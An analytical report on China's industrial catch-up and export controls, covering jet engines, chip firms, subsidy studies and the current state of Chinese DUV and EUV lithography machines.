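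China's own engine for the C919, the CJ-1000A, has taken longer still. The state engine company AECC has been developing it since 2011. It has passed most of its certification tests, according to *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (于, 2026). After certification, it must still fly on a C919, and regulators must then approve the modified aircraft. ITIF expects mass production in 2030 at the earliest, 19 years after development began, and extensive service only in the mid-2030s.

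The turbine blades of a modern jet engine work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, so manufacturers cast each blade as a single crystal with cooling channels inside. China makes good military jet engines, which face the same problem, but an airline engine must also burn little fuel and run for tens of thousands of hours. Blaugher and colleagues count only three companies that make commercial jet engines. Espionage has not been enough to close the gap. The security firm CrowdStrike believes that Chinese hackers who broke into C919 suppliers saved COMAC several years, but the airliner was still late, and its Chinese engine is not yet in service.

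### HSMC and Tsinghua Unigroup

HSMC, a start-up in Wuhan, announced in 2017 that it would build a 128-billion-yuan factory for 14 nm and 7 nm chips. Its founders had no experience in chipmaking. On paper, a private company owned 90% of HSMC and a Wuhan district owned the rest, but the private company never paid in its share of the capital. HSMC still hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, and bought an immersion DUV machine from ASML. Within weeks of the machine's arrival, HSMC pledged it, unused, to a bank for a loan of about 580 million yuan. The district took over HSMC in November 2020, and HSMC dismissed its staff a few months later without having made a chip.

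HSMC failed because the district wanted a famous project and did not check whether the investors had any money. The company had a lithography machine and some of the best engineers in the industry, so its failure is poor evidence about how hard the technology is. It does show that an announced budget can exceed what the state actually spends.

Tsinghua Unigroup, a company controlled by Tsinghua University, failed in a different way. From 2013 it borrowed heavily to buy chip firms and build memory factories, and in 2015 it tried to buy Micron for $23 billion. Much of the debt came due long before the factories could earn anything. Unigroup defaulted on a bond in November 2020. A court began its reorganization the next year, and state-backed investors took it over in 2022. In 2025 a court gave its former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption.

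But YMTC, which Unigroup helped to found, survived and is now close to the NAND frontier. China's system tolerates bankruptcies as long as a new owner takes over the factories and engineers. Spending on a company that fails can therefore still help an industry succeed, so counting failed companies makes the state's chances in an industry look worse than they are.

### Cars under joint ventures

Foreign carmakers began to build cars in China with state-owned partners in 1984. Beijing later capped foreign ownership of these joint ventures at half, hoping the Chinese partners would learn from the foreign companies. The Chinese partners got modern factories, trained workers and a steady share of the profits. They had little reason to risk that income by developing rival cars, and the foreign companies kept most engine and vehicle design at home. In 2012 a former minister for machinery, He Guangyuan,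 compared the joint ventures to opium.

In 2020, after 36 years, Chinese brands still had less than 40% of the country's passenger-car market. Much of the progress came from firms outside the old joint ventures, such as Geely and Chery. Chinese brands then took the lead mostly by switching to electric and hybrid cars, for which experience with gearboxes and combustion engines mattered much less. Blaugher and colleagues estimate that Chinese brands had about 91% of the Chinese market for these cars by 2024. A similar change in chipmaking would let China avoid lithography instead of catching up in it, but nobody can count on one.

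### Japan, South Korea and the Soviet Union

Earlier followers faced many of the same problems, and we know how their efforts ended.

| Effort | Start | Lag at first | Lag later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese lithography machines | 1976 | about 2 years in 1980 | none by the mid-1980s |
| Samsung's DRAM | 1983 | about 4 years in 1984 | none by 1992 |
| Soviet copies of IBM computers | 1967 | about 7 years in the early 1970s | about 7 years in the late 1970s |

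In 1976 the Japanese government and five electronics companies set up a four-year research consortium for advanced chips. It cost about 70 billion yen, of which the government paid roughly 40%. The consortium spent much of its effort on production equipment and ordered prototypes from the camera makers Nikon and Canon. In 1978 the American firm GCA introduced the first commercial stepper, a lithography machine that exposes one small part of the wafer, then moves the wafer to expose the next. Nikon began selling its own stepper in 1980 and overtook GCA within about five years. GCA closed in 1993.

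Japan's success is the most encouraging precedent for China, because a follower with state support took the lead in lithography itself in under ten years. Nikon made its own lenses and had decades of experience in precision optics. It also sold to Japanese memory makers, who were becoming the best in the world and reported every fault. GCA neglected complaints that its machines often broke down. But steppers were new, so Nikon was only two years behind. Those steppers also printed features about 25 times as wide as the finest that immersion DUV prints in one exposure, which is a much easier standard to meet. Even Nikon and Canon later failed to bring an EUV machine to market.

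Samsung decided to enter DRAM in 1983. It licensed a design from Micron, which needed cash, and it bought foreign equipment and hired Korean engineers who had worked in American chip companies. It started production in 1984 and lost money for several years, while profits from the group's other businesses and cheap, government-directed credit kept it going. By 1992 it was the world's largest DRAM maker. CXMT has followed a similar plan for ten years and is still two to three generations behind the leaders, partly because they now have far more experience and partly because CXMT can't buy the newest machines.

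The Soviet government decided in 1967 to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers that IBM had begun to ship in 1965. The first copies went into production in the early 1970s. IBM shipped the next family, System/370, in 1971, and its Soviet counterparts appeared in the late 1970s. Copying kept the lag in place for a simple reason. If engineers wait for each product to come out and then need c years to copy it,

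follower's date = leader's date + c,

and the lag remains c years however many generations they copy. It shrinks only if copying gets faster or the follower starts work on a generation before the leader has finished it. Samsung did the latter, often with two teams working in parallel. Soviet engineers also lacked Western equipment because of export controls, and Soviet customers had to accept whatever machine the plan assigned them. All three handicaps were present at once, so the Soviet case cannot show how much harm the embargo did by itself.

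### What separates fast from slow efforts

The need for capital explains little about why some Chinese efforts were slow or failed. Blaugher and colleagues list heavy upfront investment among the barriers that held China back, but Boullenois and colleagues find that Chinese firms advanced most where an industry was capital-intensive, had a large and often state-supported market, or was too new to have an established leader. BOE and CXMT, whose state backers tolerated years of losses, support the finding about capital-intensive industries. In aviation, the barrier is more likely to be know-how, which Blaugher and colleagues also mention.

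Some of that know-how is tacit, meaning that people learn it on the job and cannot fully write it down. This helps explain why stolen files have not produced a commercial jet engine. Raising the yield of a DRAM factory also takes tacit knowledge, but Samsung acquired it in a few years by hiring people who had done the work. The delay seems longest when only a few companies employ such people and the follower can't recruit enough of them.

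A product with many specialist suppliers can still be quick to copy. High-speed trains contain brakes, motors, signalling and control systems from different specialists, but China mastered them quickly. Foreign train makers had to form joint ventures and hand over technology to win Chinese orders, and China's imports of railway equipment fell by 62% between 2015 and 2023. The same bargain failed in cars, probably because the state railway was a single buyer that could insist on the technology, while cars were sold to millions of motorists who only wanted the car. Having many specialist suppliers becomes a serious obstacle when they can refuse to sell or teach, as under an embargo, because China then has to catch up in each speciality separately.

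Strict certification delayed the C919 and its engine. But American regulators have approved seven Chinese medicines since 2019, after trials that were, in their own way, at least as demanding as aircraft certification. Medicines are also a counterexample to Blaugher and colleagues' claim that China struggles where progress depends on basic research. Lithography machines need no government certificate, although chipmakers usually test a new one for many months before using it on valuable wafers.

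Access to foreign machines was important in solar, displays and Samsung's DRAM, but it was not enough for the state-owned carmakers, who had entire foreign factories to learn from. It was also not always necessary. American rules have long barred American chips and components from Chinese rockets and satellites, yet China met four of the five space targets that Blaugher and colleagues examine and was two years late on the fifth, a space station by 2020. But a space programme needs only a few working machines and can pay almost any price for them, whereas an AI chipmaker needs a high yield on thousands of wafers a week.

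Demanding customers helped Nikon, but such customers can also buy from other suppliers. Chinese farmers get subsidies for domestic machinery, but foreign brands still have about 80% of the high-end market because their machines are more reliable. Cotton pickers are an exception. Chinese-made pickers came to dominate the market after the United States restricted dealings with users of forced labour in Xinjiang, where most Chinese cotton grows. As with YMTC's equipment, losing access to the better foreign product seems to have helped domestic suppliers more than subsidies had.

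No factor explains every case, but most of the fast efforts had two advantages. The follower could buy, license or hire its way to a working process, and it then made enough units to correct mistakes quickly. ITIF cites low volume as one reason subsidies work less well for aircraft, jet engines and chipmaking equipment. Nikon succeeded with small volumes, but it started close behind the leader and already had most of the necessary optics. SMEE, China's main lithography company, has worked for more than two decades without either advantage. For advanced lithography, the jet engine's 19 years or more is therefore a better starting estimate than the twelve years BOE needed in displays, though the embargo's effect on buyers is a good reason to expect somewhat faster progress.

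## Statistical studies of subsidies and export controls

The industry histories document both state support and rapid growth, but they cannot establish how much of the growth would have happened without the support. German subsidies created demand for solar panels regardless of what Chinese cities did, and some cities may have subsidized solar firms because those firms were already doing well. Economists try to separate these influences by comparing cities or firms that followed similar trends until a policy affected some of them. They have used this method to study China's subsidies and, more recently, American export controls on China.

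### How to build a comparison city

The most detailed study of subsidies concerns solar panels. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues searched the solar regulations in a national legal database and found 78 city subsidies in 43 of China's 358 city-regions by 2020. These paid for installing panels (demand subsidies), making them (production subsidies) or research (innovation subsidies). For each city, they then totaled the patents, revenue, capacity and exports of its solar manufacturers, 1,718 in all, from 2004 to as late as 2020.

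The usual method for such data is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in subsidized cities with the change in other cities over the same years. It works only if both groups would have changed equally without the subsidy, which is doubtful when one is a solar hub and the other an average Chinese city. Synthetic difference-in-differences replaces the average city with a weighted mixture of cities that never subsidized solar. The method chooses the weights so that, before the policy, the mixture's trend runs parallel to that of the subsidized cities. Then

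effect = (subsidized cities after − before) − (mixture after − before).

If patents rise from 10 to 30 a year in the subsidized cities and from 6 to 14 in the mixture, the estimated effect is 20 − 8 = 12 patents a year. The mixture can start at a lower level, as it does here, as long as its earlier trend matches that of the subsidized cities. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues build a separate mixture for each outcome and for each group of cities that started subsidies in the same year, then average the results.

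If a mayor introduced a solar subsidy and also began to offer solar firms easier bank loans, the method cannot separate the two effects, so the estimate includes both. For the cities that started subsidies in 2007, the economists could match trends over only three earlier years.

### The effects of solar subsidies

After a city introduced any kind of solar subsidy, its solar firms filed about 64% more patents, or 8.4 more a year in the average city. This estimate is imprecise, as the standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 11% to 143%. The effect grew over time and was still visible 13 years later in the cities that introduced subsidies first.

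The type of subsidy mattered a great deal. No city subsidized innovation alone, so the table's last column shows innovation and production subsidies together.

| Outcome | Demand | Production | Production and innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 0.24 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Number of firms | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Revenue | 0.06 | 1.77 | 2.50 |
| Production capacity | 0.59 | 2.50 | 2.93 |
| Exports | 1.15 | 4.30 | 6.09 |

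These figures are roughly changes in natural logarithms, so an effect of b means an increase of e^b − 1. Production subsidies therefore raised patenting by about 139%. The same conversion gives a more than seventyfold rise in exports, mostly because many cities had exported almost nothing before. For the largest effects, the ranking of the subsidies is more reliable than the estimated sizes.

None of the effects of demand subsidies is statistically significant, probably because a city that pays for installations can buy its panels from anywhere in China. All the other effects in the table are significant.

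The effect on patents remains when Banares-Sanchez and colleagues weight each patent by how often later patents cite it, which is a useful check because Chinese firms often file patents for trivial changes. The effect also appears in patents for improvements to the production process, which suggests that firms learned by making panels. The economists found many other solar policies that contained announcements or exhortation but no money, and these had no measurable effect on any outcome they studied.

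### Did firms merely move?

Chinese cities' solar subsidies do not appear to have merely drawn firms from neighbouring cities, which would have brought no gain to China as a whole. In results presented in July 2026, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues estimated that solar patents rose by about 45% and solar revenue by about 85% in cities adjacent to subsidized ones, while the number of firms there showed no clear change. Correcting for the 7.3% of firms that operated in more than one city made little difference.

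That is good evidence against moves between neighbouring cities, but factories could also have moved from more distant ones. To estimate the national effect, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues built a model in which firms in all the cities compete for customers and learn from each other's innovations. They chose subsidy rates of 16% for production, 12% for innovation and 8% for demand, which made the model reproduce the measured effects on cities. Then they ran the model again without subsidies and concluded that city subsidies explain 45% of the growth in solar innovation, 38% of the growth in revenue and 50% of the fall in prices.

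The first two shares look slightly too low, apparently because they count the 2006 starting level as part of the growth. In the model, innovation grows by about 270% without subsidies, and subsidies add 300 percentage points, or 53% of the total growth. The same calculation gives 46% for revenue.

City subsidies explain half of the price fall in the study's model, but that fall is much smaller than the real one. Prices in the model halve between 2006 and 2020, whereas real module prices fell by 91% between 2004 and 2019. But the study also leaves out much of what the state did. It does not measure loans from state-owned banks, and Wuxi invested in Suntech years before the first subsidy in the data. City subsidies probably caused roughly half of the industry's growth, and the effect of all state support could well be larger.

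### Shipbuilding and the price of market share

Banares-Sanchez and colleagues estimate that each dollar of solar subsidy brought China $1.65 in benefits, not counting the value of lower carbon emissions. In the best-known study of shipbuilding, *Industrial Policy Implementation* (2025), Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur found a much less favorable result using data on individual shipyards from 1998 to 2014. China published no usable record of the subsidies, so they inferred a total of 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) from how far the yards' costs fell once the policies began.

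State support from 2006 to 2013 raised China's share of world shipbuilding by more than 40%, and 70% of the expansion displaced Japanese and South Korean shipbuilding. But each yuan of subsidy added only 0.18 yuan to Chinese shipbuilders' lifetime profits.

These two results are closer than they seem because they use different measures of benefit. The solar figure is based on extra revenue, including what firms spend on wages and materials. Treating all of that revenue as a benefit is generous, since the workers might otherwise have had jobs elsewhere. When Barwick and colleagues divide extra revenue by subsidies, they get 153% for production and investment subsidies, close to the solar figure. Solar subsidies might also look poor if judged by profit.

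Entry subsidies, such as cheap land for new yards, caused the worst waste in shipbuilding. They made up 69% of the subsidy money and failed even when judged by revenue, because they attracted small, inefficient yards that later stood idle. Subsidies paid in slumps would have raised profits nearly twice as effectively as those paid in booms, which supports BOE's practice of building display plants when prices were low. After the financial crisis, Beijing stopped new yards from opening and gave priority to a "White List" of approved yards. Returns improved, although the list favoured state-owned yards over the most efficient ones.

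Solar firms gained from innovation at other solar firms, while Barwick and colleagues found no sign that shipyards learned from the industry's growing output. In a summary of their work, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues suggest that solar did better because it was a young, high-technology industry with more left to learn. This explanation is plausible, but two industries are too few to establish it.

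### Foreign rivals and ordinary firms

A follower can also gain ground because the leaders slow down. Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz (2025), in *The Power of Industrial Policy*, studied solar firms outside China. They inferred where each firm sold its products from the countries where it held patents, then measured how strong Chinese exporters were in those markets. From 2013 onwards, patenting by the more exposed firms fell relative to patenting by the less exposed. The economists call the draft preliminary and ask readers not to cite its numbers, so only the direction of the effect is useful for now. Andres, in *Adapting to competition*, examined 10,137 firms in 15 EU countries. Among firms facing more Chinese competition, those with little accumulated knowledge innovated more, while those with the most, roughly the top tenth, innovated less. It is therefore still unclear whether Chinese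 subsidies weakened foreign solar research as a whole.

Solar also seems to be a favourable case within China, where subsidies to a typical industry probably achieve less than they did in solar. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues find that subsidies made solar firms more productive. But Branstetter, Li and Ren, who studied companies listed in China from 2007 to 2018, found little evidence that subsidies went to the more productive companies or made the recipients more productive. The International Monetary Fund economists who put the cost of Chinese industrial support at about 4% of national income also estimated that the support had lowered economy-wide productivity by about 1.2%, by drawing labour and capital into the wrong firms.

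### Evidence that export controls spurred research

Studies of export controls have a harder time finding comparable firms, because Washington chooses its targets for their importance. A US rule from 2007 offers a partial solution. It required licences for certain civilian goods when the seller knew, or should have known, that they were meant for military use in China. Officials first proposed to cover 77 categories of goods, then dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported the controlled goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

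The rule cut the affected firms' imports of the controlled goods from the United States by 89.5% relative to the comparison firms. Their imports from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other suppliers filled only part of the gap. The affected firms then spent 49.1% more on research and filed 41.3% more patents. Their patents in unrelated technologies also rose by 41.6%, so they weren't only trying to replace what they had lost. Their sales fell by 3.4%.

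Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods responded more narrowly, with patents related to those goods rising by 361% while their other patents hardly changed. The percentage is large because these firms started with almost no related patents, going from about 0.02 to 0.09 per firm each year. Liu and colleagues had to infer who supplied whom from 2014 tax records, seven years after the rule, so they may have counted some suppliers that entered the business because of it.

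The comparison between the two groups of importers is fairly convincing, but officials dropped the 18 categories partly because they mattered less to the Chinese military, so the two groups may have differed from the start. When Liu and colleagues compared only closely matched firms, the rise in patents remained, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant.

### Evidence that they slowed firms down

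The Entity List targets named companies instead of particular goods. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola et al., 2024), a World Bank study, matched firms listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted Chinese firms in the same sector that had similar patent records. Once listed, the firms filed 9.9% fewer patents than their matches, or 14.0% fewer when weighted for quality.

The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Listing cut those contacts, and contacts with inventors in Japan, South Korea and other advanced Asian economies did not make up for the loss. Firms with the largest stocks of patents suffered less. Cao and colleagues also found that, beyond the listed firms, patenting fell a little in fields that use the sanctioned technologies and rose a little in the fields that supply them.

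Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, followed companies' accounts from 2012 to 2024 and estimated that listing also reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%. It did not significantly affect solvency, so most listed firms shrank without going out of business. Some of the measured decline may not be real, because the data would also show a decline if a company moved its business to a new, unlisted affiliate.

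*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*, a 2025 study of patent data, found that American applicants filed 12 to 40% fewer patents in China in the restricted fields than in others. The drop is probably better evidence of weakening business ties than of lost information, because patents describe how inventions work and these inventors can still publish theirs in the United States.

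### Why the results conflict

Even studies of the same policy, the U.S. Entity List, disagree about its effect on innovation. Albertson and colleagues cite four papers that found more research or patenting after firms were added to the list, and *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* reports the same for companies on mainland stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022. But Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, used data from 2015 to 2022 to match firms on the list with firms not on it, and found no increase in research spending, in total or as a share of sales.

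| Study | Control | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule on goods | importers of goods dropped from the rule | patents up 41.3% |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | unlisted firms with similar patents | patents down 9.9% |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List | matched unlisted firms | no rise in research spending |
| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List | unlisted firms | revenue down 58% |

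The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Research spending as a share of sales can rise simply because sales have fallen. Cao and colleagues count only invention patents, while Liu and colleagues also count utility models, which are easier to get. The studies also cover different firms. The Entity List includes Huawei and large defence groups, which already did a lot of research and had more foreign partners to lose, whereas most of the response in 2007 came from private firms.

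Controls probably both slow firms that depend on foreign colleagues and encourage research at firms that can sell a substitute. Cao and colleagues found less patenting at sanctioned firms but more in the fields that supply them, and the suppliers in the 2007 study responded in the same direction. For chips, this would mean controls can hurt SMIC while helping the Chinese companies that hope to sell it machines.

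### Buying from someone else

A third response to controls is to buy the product from another country. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, compares exports of 32 kinds of chip-related goods before and after four rounds of American controls between 2020 and 2023. It uses monthly trade data from January 2017 to August 2024. American exports of chips to China fell by 21%, but exports of chipmaking equipment to China from the other main producing countries rose by 66.2%, or about $11.45 billion a year. These equipment exports rose by 139% from the European Union and by 65% from Japan, but fell from Taiwan.

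It is hard to know how much of this increase the controls caused. China was building many chip factories in these years, and the comparison cannot fully separate their demand for machines from a switch away from American suppliers. Some buyers were also stocking up before the Dutch and Japanese rules took effect. But Chinese chipmakers could still buy a great deal of foreign equipment until at least 2024, so for most kinds of machine, the pressure to buy Chinese equipment was weaker than the list of controls suggests. That pressure should grow if the allies close the remaining gaps in their controls.

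### From many firms to one machine

The response of domestic suppliers is the finding that applies best to lithography. Suppliers responded both after the 2007 rule and in the supplying fields that Cao and colleagues studied, and YMTC's quick move to Chinese equipment is consistent with this.

The solar results apply less well to lithography. They are averages over 43 subsidized cities and many hundreds of firms, so the average could rise even if many projects failed. China has only a few serious lithography efforts, and there is no comparison group for them. Patents are also a poor measure of progress in lithography. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues estimate that a new patent raises a solar firm's later output by just under 6%, because a slightly better process immediately makes panels slightly cheaper. A better mirror for an EUV machine, however, produces no chips until the whole machine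 works.

Solar firms also learned from each other, and from foreign equipment suppliers who wanted their business. Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, find that knowledge also crosses borders in the chip industry, probably through each factory's customers and suppliers. But they stress that companies share it deliberately and can refuse to. ASML is the main holder of lithography knowledge, and governments increasingly prevent it from sharing that knowledge with China. Chinese engineers therefore have to learn mostly from each other and from machines already in the country.

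If a lithography machine needs a fixed amount of research, and an embargo raises yearly research by 49%, as in the 2007 study, the work would take 1/1.49, or about two-thirds, of the time. Applied to the jet engine's 19 years, that gives roughly 13. This rough estimate overstates the likely speedup, because some tests have to wait for the results of earlier ones regardless of funding, and because Chinese lithography was already a national priority before the embargo, so its research budget had less room to grow than the average importer's. The statistical evidence supports some acceleration but gives little reason to expect an embargo to halve the time.

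## What China's lithography machines can do now

A state-owned company in Shanghai has reportedly begun to build immersion DUV machines, and a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen has a prototype that produces EUV light. Neither project has publicly shown a working chip. The machines' commercial value will depend more on how accurately and reliably they print thousands of wafers than on the finest line they can print. Earlier Chinese machines fell short on accuracy and reliability.

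### Inside an immersion scanner

The light in an immersion machine comes from an argon fluoride (ArF) laser that fires several thousand pulses a second. The pulses pass through the mask and then a column of lenses, which shrinks the mask's pattern to a quarter of its size. Pure water fills the gap between the last lens and the wafer. Engineers call the machine a scanner because it lights only a narrow strip of the mask at a time and sweeps the mask and the wafer past the light in opposite directions.

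The stage that carries the wafer has to change direction several times a second and put each exposure within a few nanometres of the right place. ASML's scanners have two stages, so they can measure one wafer while exposing another. The light changes the chemistry of the resist, a film on the wafer that has to be made for the specific wavelength. A developer then washes away the exposed parts or, with some resists, the unexposed parts.

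The optics limit how fine a pattern one exposure can print:

smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength, and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor k₁ depends on the rest of the process and cannot go below 0.25, as SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps in the New China Lithography* explains. In air NA cannot exceed 1, but water raises it to 1.35. The limit for immersion DUV is therefore 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm, and in practice factories reach about 40 nm.

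Multipatterning gets around this limit. TSMC and SMIC used a form called self-aligned quadruple patterning for their 7 nm-class chips. The factory prints a line, deposits a thin film on both sides of it and removes the line, which leaves two finer lines. Repeating this turns the two into four. SemiAnalysis thinks a factory could make even the finest metal lines of TSMC's 5 nm-class process without EUV.

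### How EUV differs

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. In ASML's design, a generator releases about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. A laser hits each droplet twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a plasma that emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. A curved mirror collects the light and sends it towards the mask, which is also a mirror.

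Even the best EUV mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light, so after ten reflections about 3% remains (0.7¹⁰). If the source is weak, very little light reaches the wafer, and the machine has to expose each chip for longer. But EUV produces a much finer image. With an NA of 0.33, the formula above gives a limit of about 10 nm.

### Overlay, throughput and uptime

Overlay is the error in placing one pattern on top of another. It matters even more with multipatterning, because several exposures must line up within a single layer. Throughput is the number of wafers a machine exposes in an hour, and uptime is the share of time it is available for production. ASML's leading immersion machines expose 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

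Suppose that a rival scanner exposes half as many wafers an hour and is available 60% of the time, while ASML's is available 90% of the time. It does a third as much work:

0.5 × 0.6 / 0.9 ≈ 0.33

A government that cares more about supply than cost can make up for this by buying three machines instead of one. But extra machines cannot make up for poor overlay, because they would only produce more faulty wafers. Overlay is therefore the most important unknown about any new Chinese scanner.

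### SMEE's two decades

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was founded in 2002 to build a dry ArF scanner (one without water) for a national research programme. It fell well short, and Beijing renewed the effort in 2008, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. SMEE had a prototype in 2011, the SSA600, for 90 nm chips. Around the same time, it sold a machine that was easier to build, using 248 nm krypton fluoride (KrF) light, which brought in about $50 million before SMEE discontinued it for lack of interest.

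SMEE's only steady sales have been of i-line machines, which use 365 nm light and suit the oldest kinds of chips. CSIS puts SMEE's share of the world i-line market at 4%. Most of SMEE's customers seem to use its machines for packaging. In 2025 the company moved its packaging business into a new firm, AMIES, to concentrate on scanners for making chips.

Tom's Hardware reports that the SSA600 was in mass production in May 2025, but the AI Futures Project finds negligible sales and no evidence that SMEE has shipped a dry ArF machine. Either way, few chipmakers wanted one. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics, not industrial engineers, had tested the country's lithography machines, and that no chipmaker had dared to run one in its factory.

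SMEE's immersion machine, the SSA800, is even harder to find. In December 2023 a shareholder announced online that SMEE had developed a scanner for 28 nm chips, but the post soon disappeared. Two years later a government contract for a machine called the SSC800/10 revived the rumours. That machine was a KrF scanner with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay of 15 nm, priced at about 110 million yuan. Because a contract commits the seller to a specification, this one is probably the best public guide to what SMEE could reliably build at the end of 2025.

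In November 2026 SMEE made the larger claim that more than 90% of the key components in its chipmaking scanners are Chinese and that the machines are moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). The claim may well be true of KrF and i-line machines, which have been within SMEE's reach for years, but a scanner with 90% Chinese components can still depend on a foreign lens.

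According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, the technical roadmap for Made in China 2025 called for Chinese suppliers to provide half of the country's 90 nm lithography machines before 2020, for domestic immersion machines before 2025, and for domestic EUV machines before 2030. SMEE missed the first two targets.

### Yuliangsheng and Aishengna

A younger company, Yuliangsheng, got further with immersion lithography in about three years. It was founded in Shanghai in 2022 with 1 billion yuan of registered capital and belongs to SiCarrier, a toolmaker that grew out of Huawei. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing a Yuliangsheng scanner for 28 nm chips. According to Tom's Hardware, chip factories had reportedly received three of the machines by the end of the year.

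The Financial Times compared the scanner to ASML's NXT:1950i, a design from 2008. The AI Futures Project places the prototype slightly earlier, around ASML's machines of 2007. Reports that the Chinese machine can reach 7 nm through multipatterning therefore warrant some caution. Chipmakers used the 1950i with double patterning to make chips down to about 22 nm. ASML didn't introduce the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm-class chips and which Chinese factories have bought in large numbers, until 2015. A scanner that can print a fine line can't necessarily place four patterns accurately enough to make a 7 nm chip. That accuracy depends on the scanner's overlay, and nobody has published a figure for it.

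In July 2026 The Information reported that an unnamed state-backed company had begun making immersion scanners. It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. Reuters, citing one anonymous source, then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. According to the Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), Aishengna was founded in August 2023, has 7 billion yuan of registered capital from two state-owned shareholders, and has no website. It has absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, with which it shares an address. The source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

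The merger may partly be a response to a call for consolidation in March 2026, when a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of several leading chip companies described China's toolmakers as "small, fragmented, and weak," according to Tom's Hardware. People in the industry also see the new company as a way around sanctions on its better-known predecessors, according to *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동* (박, 2026).

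Reports differ on whether the first five machines have reached customers. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had delivered them. A day earlier, Reuters had written that it expected deliveries during 2026. At the end of October, Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, wrote that chipmakers "may receive" a machine later in the year, but he cites the July Reuters report, so his article adds no new evidence. Five deliveries by July also seem early given a plan to make about five in the whole year. DIGITIMES may be right, or may be counting earlier test machines, but no buyer has confirmed a delivery.

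Even if Aishengna keeps to its schedule, it would make few machines. ASML supplies about 130 immersion systems in a typical year, so Aishengna's five would equal about 4% of ASML's output, and 20 would equal 15%. Chiu puts the number of DUV machines that China relies on for advanced chips at 343. Two years of planned production would add 25, or about 7%, and the first of them are for testing on production lines, not for volume output.

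ASML's shares fell 8% on the news, but bank analysts were calmer. According to 박, Bank of America estimated that ASML would lose only 2.4% of its revenue if China made all the machines planned for 2027. JPMorgan's analysts pointed out that a handful of scanners does not prove that a factory can use them for high-volume production. That is true for now, but the purchase mandate for new factories should give Aishengna what SMEE rarely had: customers who will run its machines even if the first ones are poor.

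### The EUV prototype

China's EUV machine is at a much earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. According to the summary of that report in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025), former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines and worked under aliases to keep the project secret. Since 2019, China had offered foreign-trained chip specialists signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan and help buying a home. Sources in the project said it would have been nearly impossible without these people.

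The prototype contains parts from older ASML machines and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Some came through intermediary companies that hid the buyer. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them, and earn a bonus when they succeed. The government leads the project, and Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved. According to Tom's Hardware, more than 3,000 researchers are taking part.

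The machine produces EUV light but had not made a working chip when Reuters reported on it, and in July 2026 Reuters still described it as years from production. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, casts doubt on Reuters's earlier report because Beijing has often overstated its progress in chipmaking equipment.

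The AI Futures Project considers China's EUV machine closest to the demonstration tools that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. ASML's customers first used EUV in commercial production in 2019. Chinese engineers know which approach worked, so they can skip mistakes such as ASML's early attempt to use xenon instead of tin. But ASML spent much of its time making a working machine reliable enough for factory use, and knowing the right design shortens that work less.

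### How bright the light is

Chinese groups have published more about the light source than about any other part of an EUV machine. Engineers judge a source by its power and its conversion efficiency, the share of the laser's energy that becomes usable EUV light.

| Source | EUV power | Conversion efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's production machines | about 600 W | about 5.5% needed for commercial use |
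| Harbin Institute of Technology | about 100 W | – |
| Lin Nan's group | – | 3.42% |
| Langdao Silex | over 15 W | over 2% |

The first three rows come from Tom's Hardware. The Harbin group makes its plasma with a laser-assisted electrical discharge, a different method from ASML's. Lin Nan, a former head of light-source technology at ASML, leads a team at the Shanghai Institute of Optics that fires a solid-state laser at tin.

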